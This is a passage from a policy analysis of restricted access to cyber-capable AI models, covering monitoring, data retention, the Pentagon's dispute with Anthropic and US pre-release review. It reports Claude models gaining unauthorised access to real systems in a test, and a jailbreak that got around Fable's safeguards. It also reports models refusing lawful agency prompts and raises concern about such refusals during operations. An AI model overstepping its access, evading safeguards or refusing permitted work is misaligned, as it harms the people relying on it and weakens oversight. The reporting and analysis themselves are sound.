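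Monitoring also has to cover the models' own behaviour, since an honest user can lose control of an AI agent. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside tester's environment had mistakenly given them internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to use an "auto-review" mode in Codex, its coding tool. This mode assesses actions that need extra permissions before the agent takes them, and can block destructive ones. OpenAI also advises customers to keep agents away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to specify which systems they may touch. Customers have to implement most of this advice themselves.

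### Limits on use and loss of access

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit access to approved work and approved parts of an organisation. OpenAI allows customers to use Daybreak only internally, in the workspace or project named in the approval, and forbids them to resell it or build it into their own products. Anthropic can remove users who use their access to serve clients without its separate approval.

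Software enforces a few of these limits. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic withdraws access for policy violations at its "sole discretion", and its guide does not describe a warning, a notice period or an appeal. A mistaken suspension could hamper a security firm's response to an ongoing attack.

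How often that happens is hard to tell. Neither Anthropic's guide nor OpenAI's overview gives a number of detections, false alarms or suspensions.

Anthropic's search of older conversations gives some idea of what flags might look like in practice, although it concerned biology and contractors, not cyber programmes. From May 2025 to April 2026, a wrong setting turned off both Anthropic's biological classifiers and the logging of flags for about 50,000 people whom outside vendors had hired to give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later used one of its models to search the stored conversations, and that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read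 those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might be dual-use.

So about 95% of the flags pointed to Anthropic's own teams or to deliberate tests. A cyber programme may have a similar problem, because it admits people whose normal work resembles an attack. The episode also supports retaining transcripts, because Anthropic could not have filled an eleven-month gap in its monitoring, even partly, without them.

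### The conflict with confidentiality

For a company's security team, 30 days of stored prompts can amount to a list of the company's unfixed security flaws. Law firms, banks and hospitals also have duties to their own clients and patients. Many such customers had negotiated zero data retention, which means the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic's new retention rule overrode those agreements for Mythos-class models. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and saw a real risk to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", according to a passage quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

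On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which would look for patterns across requests while keeping the content from OpenAI's staff. The data stays on infrastructure the customer controls. In a version still in development, it would stay on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When automated systems detect a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, and can use this to decide whether to act against the account. The customer sees the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal.

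In September, Anthropic announced a scheme, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic there and send flags directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Anthropic designed the scheme with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Help Net Security points out in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that a regulated firm then has to staff the alert queue itself.

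The two designs handle a dishonest customer differently. An employer has good reason to investigate a flag if a thief has stolen an employee's account, but if the organisation or the head of its security team is misusing the model, an alert sent only to the customer may reach the people responsible. Under OpenAI's design, the provider at least learns that something is wrong, though its staff would have to judge a security firm's account from a category and a severity rating. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement what it would do if a customer ignored a flag.

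OpenAI and Anthropic both announced their systems before releasing them, and only OpenAI's appears to have reached the cyber programmes. OpenAI had not made the technical details public when it previewed its system, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The system is now part of the setup for projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention. Anthropic aimed to make Enterprise Frontier Safeguards broadly available in the autumn, but at the start of December its guide described general availability as still to come.

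In the meantime, Anthropic lets organisations that are already exempt from data retention keep that exemption when they use the Cyber Verification Program for internal work. These organisations get reduced safeguards on Anthropic's most capable cyber models, although the company lacks the stored prompts it calls essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. Under its general zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it could notice that an account triggered them repeatedly but could not go back and read what the user had asked.

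### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

The best-documented failure of access control so far involved people whom no programme had admitted. On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. A person familiar with the matter supported this with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said that the group had used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity (SiliconANGLE (2026)). According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), the access involved a group member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly still had access when the story appeared.

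Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had found no evidence that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*).

Anthropic gave more detail in its risk report of 14 August. After an outside tip in April, it confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that the access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody obtained model weights or customer data. The dates and the vendor connection closely match Bloomberg's story, so this is very probably the same incident, although The Next Web does not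 make the link.

Hosted access limited the damage. The group never had the model's weights, so Anthropic could end the group's use of the model within hours of finding out.

Detection worked much less well. Anthropic learned of the access from an outsider, about two weeks after Mythos Preview became reachable. Vetting the Glasswing partners more strictly would not have helped, since the contractors worked for Anthropic's own suppliers. Classifiers that look for harmful requests might not have helped either, if the group's requests were as harmless as Bloomberg's source claimed. To notice an intruder whose requests are harmless, a provider has to compare each account's activity with its owner's assigned work. The biological classifiers were also off on the vendor platforms, including for Mythos Preview, so even a dangerous biology request might have gone through unrecorded.

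The 30-day retention rule came two months later. It would preserve the evidence of a two-week intrusion, but someone would still need a reason to examine it.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Giving more people access does make a leak more likely, but the forum group reportedly got in through a supplier, not a partner. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but the only evidence he offered was the group's success. The incident shows that a provider has to apply the same controls to its own contractors as to the organisations it admits.

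## Access for government agencies

Anthropic could end the forum group's use of Mythos Preview because it controlled the group's access to the model. It doesn't have that control over some of the models it supplies to the US government. Agencies test AI models before release and use them to defend their own systems and to support military and intelligence operations. For operations in particular, the provider may deliver a model that it can't monitor or switch off afterwards.

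### Testing, defence and operations

The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models for dangerous abilities, in some cases before release. In 2024 the two bodies, then under other names, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. Testers need a version whose safeguards won't block the test, since a refusal reveals little about what the model could have done. They don't need the weights, because they can send requests to the provider's servers. The provider may then be able to read the test questions, which is awkward if those questions draw on classified knowledge of weapons or hacking methods.

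An agency that defends its own systems needs much the same access as a bank does. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several US agencies before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos Preview, and it later gave access to government partners, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Where public-sector security teams use Mythos through the ordinary hosted service, Anthropic can withdraw their access, as it can for any other admitted user. Some defensive work also involves classified government systems, and in June a US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in such systems during an authorised test, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026).

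US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. It accesses these models through platforms owned by Anthropic's partners.

### Who controls the model on Pentagon systems

More is publicly known about how Claude Gov is controlled than about how most military software is, because the details became evidence in a lawsuit. The table compares Claude Gov with Anthropic's ordinary hosted service, using the facts the district court treated as undisputed.

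| | Ordinary hosted service | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Anthropic or a cloud partner | The Pentagon or its contractors |
| Who can read the prompts | Approved Anthropic reviewers, if automated systems flag a conversation | Not Anthropic |
| What the monitoring does | Detects harmful activity and can block it | Records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything; Anthropic cannot see the scores |
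| Who decides on a new version | Anthropic | The Pentagon, after it and the cloud providers have tested the version |
| Who can stop the model | Anthropic | Not Anthropic |
| What limits its use | Contract terms, partly enforced by software | Contract terms only |

A deployed Claude model does not change on its own. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement and supply it for testing. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises that testing. Most of this comes from the company's sworn statements, but the government did not rebut them.

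Any logs of what users asked therefore stay with the government and its contractors. Anthropic searches traffic on its hosted service for suspicious patterns but cannot do so here. If an agency misused the model, someone inside the government would have to notice and act.

Anthropic keeps some influence over how agencies use its models through training and through the usage policy in the contract. Training happens before delivery and can leave a model inclined to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. By January 2026, the usage policy for Pentagon platforms permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and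 offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, broadly the use of AI to kill without a human decision.

### "Any lawful use"

For most of the time it used Claude, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing.

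On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to the account the district court accepted as undisputed, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs and spies out of military technology. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

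Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

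The determination relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party" that might disable or alter its model during a military operation. On 4 March, two days after writing the memorandum, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

Civilian agencies had already begun to comply. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

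OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon around the time of its break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". In May the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies. If the Pentagon followed Hegseth's January instruction, those contracts contain the term that Anthropic refused.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

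Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, it challenged the designation made under a 2010 procurement law, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors. In the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, it challenged the designation made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

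Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended all the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology in his announcement. She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand, and that the 2010 law did not cover it. That law concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system.

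Lin considered the stated fear of sabotage a pretext. If Hegseth had believed it, he would hardly have threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying the military, and Michael would hardly have kept negotiating. By the time of her ruling, the government had largely abandoned its claim that the company had a back door into deployed models. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

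The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. They also asked whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivery (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Whitford (2026) reported that Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

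In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), issued on 25 September, two of the three judges outvoted Henderson and upheld the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), they rejected the retaliation claim and thought it reasonable to designate Anthropic after it refused the contract terms. Their opinion described a "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation.

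The rulings differ partly because the statutes do. The 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", while the older one requires an adversary. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

The judges also had different dangers in mind. Lin concentrated on whether Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and the evidence shows it cannot. The majority referred to "overly constrained" models, which could refuse an order because of their training, without any interference. The disease-control agency's experience shows on a small scale that this can happen. But any developer's model might refuse, so the possibility alone is a weak reason to single out one company. Anthropic was different because it had announced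 two uses it would not support, and the Pentagon could reasonably wonder whether those views would affect the training of later models. The Pentagon already tests each model before deployment, which should catch some refusals, but probably not those that occur only in rare situations.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

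For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own information systems and bar contractors from building it into them. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. Civilian agencies can therefore use Claude, and an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts can use it for non-military work.

The extent of the phase-out is less clear. According to Clearinghouse, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts and started to remove Claude in March. But government lawyers later argued in San Francisco that Anthropic had suffered no lasting harm, partly because its federal contracts had not yet been terminated. The six months that Trump and Hegseth allowed for the phase-out ended on 27 August, the day Lin ruled.

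### The NSA and Mythos

In April Axios reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's most restricted model, Mythos Preview, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and conducts cyberattacks on foreign adversaries. According to other news reports from that time, which the district court cited, NASA was also deploying the model and the White House budget office was preparing rules for its use by agencies.

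Anthropic confirmed part of this in sworn evidence, saying that it had given government partners access to Mythos and was in frequent contact with several agencies about how to use the model. It also described "productive and constructive" talks between Amodei and senior White House officials on 17 April. The government offered Lin no evidence to explain why it would work this way with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

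Lin had suspended the president's ban in March, so the NSA was not necessarily defying it. But the designation under the 2018 law was still in force and applies to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. Whether the agency had an exemption is not public.

The claims about offensive use are much less certain. In early June the Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to the NSA to help it use Mythos. Headlines presented this as use in attacks, for example *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026). But *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same report, states that it was unclear whether the agency was actively using the model or the engineers in hacking operations. In August a Russian security site published *Военные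 США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), which claims that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on networks in Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. A claim this serious deserves little weight without an official or documentary source.

Offensive use would not in itself have broken either of the two limits Anthropic kept, and its policy for Pentagon platforms expressly allowed offensive cyber operations. But using the model offensively would have gone beyond the purpose of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic presented as defensive. If the reports are right, the public description of Mythos Preview as a tool for repairing software left out a significant user.

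Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in late June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### May a provider limit lawful government use?

Hegseth's case begins with democratic authority. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and elected leaders decide what it does within those bounds. A company's contract adds prohibitions that no voter approved, and the company may claim a say in interpreting them. Commanders also need to know in advance that a tool will work for lawful uses in an emergency that nobody foresaw when writing the contract. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. During an attack, that call could cause a dangerous delay.

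Lin gave a less alarming reading of this episode, treating it as an offer to allow exceptions to the policy. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Still, a commander who needed an exception would have had to ask for it.

Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. For the limit on autonomous killing, it argued that Claude was not reliable enough, and that a developer knows its model's failures better than a customer does. A manufacturer makes a similar judgement when it refuses to certify an engine for a certain load. If better models or tests proved this judgement wrong, Anthropic could lift the limit without changing its principles.

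Anthropic argued that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, so a promise to stay within the law would permit more than the public has ever agreed to. This is harder to defend as a supplier's business, because the company would be enforcing a limit that Congress has not set. Anthropic replied that it was not trying to bind the Pentagon, only declining to sell one product for one purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

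Anthropic could neither see a forbidden use nor stop one, which weakens Hegseth's accusation that the company was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. It also weakens the claim that the limits would have protected Americans from surveillance, because they would have done so only as far as the Pentagon chose to honour them. For outsiders to verify a limit, an inspector would need access to the classified logs, and neither side's contract position, as described in court, included an inspector.

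Neither court ordered Anthropic to drop its limits. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, and the Washington judges upheld an exclusion, so the company can still refuse to drop them. The courts disagree about what consequences the government may impose for a refusal. Anthropic would have lost customers with no connection to its Pentagon work because of Hegseth's order to military contractors, and it expected the measures together to reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, under which the government might have tried to take away the company's choice, but he did not carry out that threat.

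Anthropic argues in its petition that US companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Even if the full court disagrees with the panel, other providers have seen how quickly a contract dispute can affect the rest of a company's business. A provider with less money or fewer civilian customers might agree to such demands sooner.

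### Allied governments

Foreign governments have also sought access to Mythos, and NATO and ENISA reportedly obtained it in June. This does not automatically give member states' own agencies access.

Allied governments' access also depends on Washington. The Commerce Department's June order barring foreign nationals from Mythos 5 made no general exception for allies. The first users to regain access were a small group of American cybersecurity firms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. An allied government that relied on Mythos 5 would have had to wait while private US companies regained access, whatever Anthropic preferred.

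The same dependence affects testing. The UK AI Security Institute can examine an American model before release only if the developer provides it and the US government does not object.

An ally could protect itself from a sudden cut-off by running a model on its own classified network, as the Pentagon does with Claude Gov. Anthropic could then no longer monitor how that government used the model, and the US government would probably have to approve sending the weights abroad. The ally would still need Anthropic for every new version, so a refusal to supply upgrades could eventually leave it with an outdated model.

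## The US government's part in choosing who is admitted

The US government's say over who can use the most capable American models dates mostly from June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to let the government test their models early and help choose the first users. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models. Complying with the executive order is voluntary, but critics doubt that developers who saw what happened to Anthropic can still feel free to decline.

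### What the order provides

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to produce a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark for measuring a model's cyber abilities. The director of the NSA then decides whether the model is a covered frontier model, after consulting officials such as the national cyber director.

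Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners who will receive it early.

In the order, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on the partners' early access, so a model could stay with them and the government indefinitely.

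| Provision | What the order settles | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Tests of cyber abilities, under a classified process | The threshold; which developers may see their results, since agencies share them "as appropriate" |
| Designation | The NSA director decides | Whether the director may designate a model whose developer never asked; how a developer can dispute the decision |
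| Government access | Up to 30 days, with protection for trade secrets | Whether access ends when the model goes to partners |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government select them together, partly to protect critical infrastructure | Who qualifies; who prevails in a disagreement; how long early access lasts |
| Licensing | The section authorises no mandatory licence, preclearance or permit | What happens to a developer that declines |

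The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company left off the partner list can't use the order to challenge its exclusion. The government could also widen access, because the order tells CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

The order promising not to require a licence followed a dispute over an earlier draft. According to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026), the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Some objected that the draft would slow American companies in their race with China, while others feared that voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Twelve days later,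 Trump signed a version that cut the government's access from 90 days to 30 and kept the disclaimer about licensing. OpenAI said it would take part, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Anthropic also welcomed it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, had already completed more than 40 model assessments under publicly announced agreements with developers. A week after the order, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing information about them. Its parent agency is only consulted on the design of the new process, and the NSA makes the designation.

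### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June. It ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in its lawsuit for records about the government's AI policy.

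Fable 5 was a public product. Anthropic could have blocked connections from abroad, but it couldn't determine the citizenship of someone in Chicago from an internet address, or that of an American company's staff from the company's contract. To keep serving Americans, it would have had to establish each user's nationality that evening. Instead, it disabled both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig later advised AI developers and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they needed controls for checking users' nationality.

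The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, nearly all new releases would stop.

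Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The jailbreak report apparently came from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The government's new benchmark cannot have settled the matter, because agencies had until August to finish it.

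### Approved customers first

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had stronger safeguards. Officials may have trusted the vetting of Mythos users more than the safeguards that the reported jailbreak got around. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were fully available to their usual customers again on 1 July.

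OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, but only to about 20 customers. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. OpenAI judged that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, but acknowledged that it could pose unforeseen risks in combination with other tools. On 8 July, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

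Accounts of the government's part in the first release differ. AsiaOne reported that only customers approved by the administration could use Sol. OpenAI referred to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that it only told officials their names.

Records from the lawsuit suggest that the government did more than receive names. In October the Office of the National Cyber Director listed the documents it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list. The list includes 28 messages to AI developers, almost all emails, dated 25 June to 17 September, which identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The office said the names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes.

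So developers apparently proposed customers and the government approved them, which also fits reports that summer that the White House was choosing who received new models. This had been going on for five weeks before the framework was finished. The list of documents doesn't show whether the office ever removed a name. If it did, federal officials were deciding which companies could use a new model first; otherwise, the developers were still choosing and the government was adding a delay.

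How the trusted-partner list relates to the joint reviews for Anthropic's Specialized Access is not public.

### Gold Eagle

The order also required an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by 2 July. The White House, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle, according to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates who scans which software, confirms that reported flaws are real, and sets priorities for repairing them. Without coordination, many admitted users scanning the same software are likely to find the same flaws and send its maintainers duplicate reports. Participation is voluntary.

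Gold Eagle could give the government early knowledge of the flaws users find, although it does not select those users. A central store of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. Another risk is that the NSA, which the Treasury had to consult in setting up the clearinghouse, could use the flaws itself, since it also attacks foreign networks. The order gives repair as the clearinghouse's purpose but does not bar agencies from exploiting a flaw before the patch is ready.

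Companies share this information under a 2015 law that protects them from some lawsuits and disclosures. Protect Democracy noted in a September filing that these protections would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them, and quoted a senior official who said that without them "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate had passed a stopgap bill to extend them, but its prospects in the House were uncertain. Funding was also uncertain because the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for 2027.

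### The framework nobody may read

The voluntary framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, one day before the deadline. Officials presented it on 4 August to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The White House planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Some people at the meeting told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, that they had received little guidance, while others thought this was natural for a framework that would change with the technology.

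Officials said they were exempting open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but might include them later. The exemption is questionable on security grounds, because a check before release matters more for these models when nobody can recall the weights after they are downloaded.

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, along with the identities of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the scheme. It sued on 1 September. The government soon produced 132 pages, but the AI critic Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government then declined to produce the key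 documents. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, responding for itself and the three other defendants, withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages.

The office withheld the framework and the partner list partly under an exemption for classified national security information. Protect Democracy had argued in advance that the order requires secrecy only for the benchmark, and that the government had already shown the framework to private companies. The office also said that the names came from companies' confidential customer lists. That is a reasonable ground for withholding the names, since attackers would like to know which organisations hold a restricted model, but a much weaker one for withholding the criteria.

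Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the administration set deadlines with AI companies under a separate, nonbinding accord. These deadlines do not settle the dispute over the framework.

In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, an American developer might have to choose between the US review and early testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

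### The legal authority and its limits

The executive order invokes no specific statute. It needs none as long as it only invites companies to cooperate, but a mandatory permit would need a legal basis, and Just Security expects that courts would quickly block one without it. The government has not published its legal reasoning. When Protect Democracy asked for records of the legal authority, the government identified only a May draft of the executive order, which included discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers, and withheld it.

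The export directive had a statutory basis, though a disputed one. The export rules that the Commerce Department administers under the Export Control Reform Act allow it to notify a company confidentially that a particular export now needs a licence, and the letter to Anthropic was such a notice. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether using a hosted model is an export.

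When a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the rules can treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and someone using Fable never sees the weights or the code. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

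The department's best reply may be that users could distill a model, which means training an imitation on its answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. However, the rules exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The mere possibility of copying therefore does not seem enough to make access a deemed export.

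The provisions cited in the letter create further difficulties. One covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals, including British and Japanese users, and identified no military use. Another allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits the stated concern better but does not settle whether access to a model is an export. Commerce could in principle have put model weights on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that created that category. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but Congress has excluded "informational materials" from it, and a model's answers may well count as such materials.

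Shevlane had recommended hosted access because users never receive the model. That also makes hosted access a poor fit for export law, which mainly regulates transfers of goods and information. Legion LegalTech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The directive had worked despite the doubts about its authority, because a company given ninety minutes to comply has to do so before it can go to court.

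### Whether this amounts to licensing

In a licensing system, a developer needs official permission to release a model and faces a penalty for releasing one without it. Anthropic was in that position from 12 to 30 June, at least for foreign users. The letter explicitly required a licence, and Americans were also affected because nationality was hard to check.

OpenAI, by contrast, received a request, and nobody has produced a legal order behind it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the directive served as an implicit threat to every other developer, so the steps together amount to licensing even though no single step does. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

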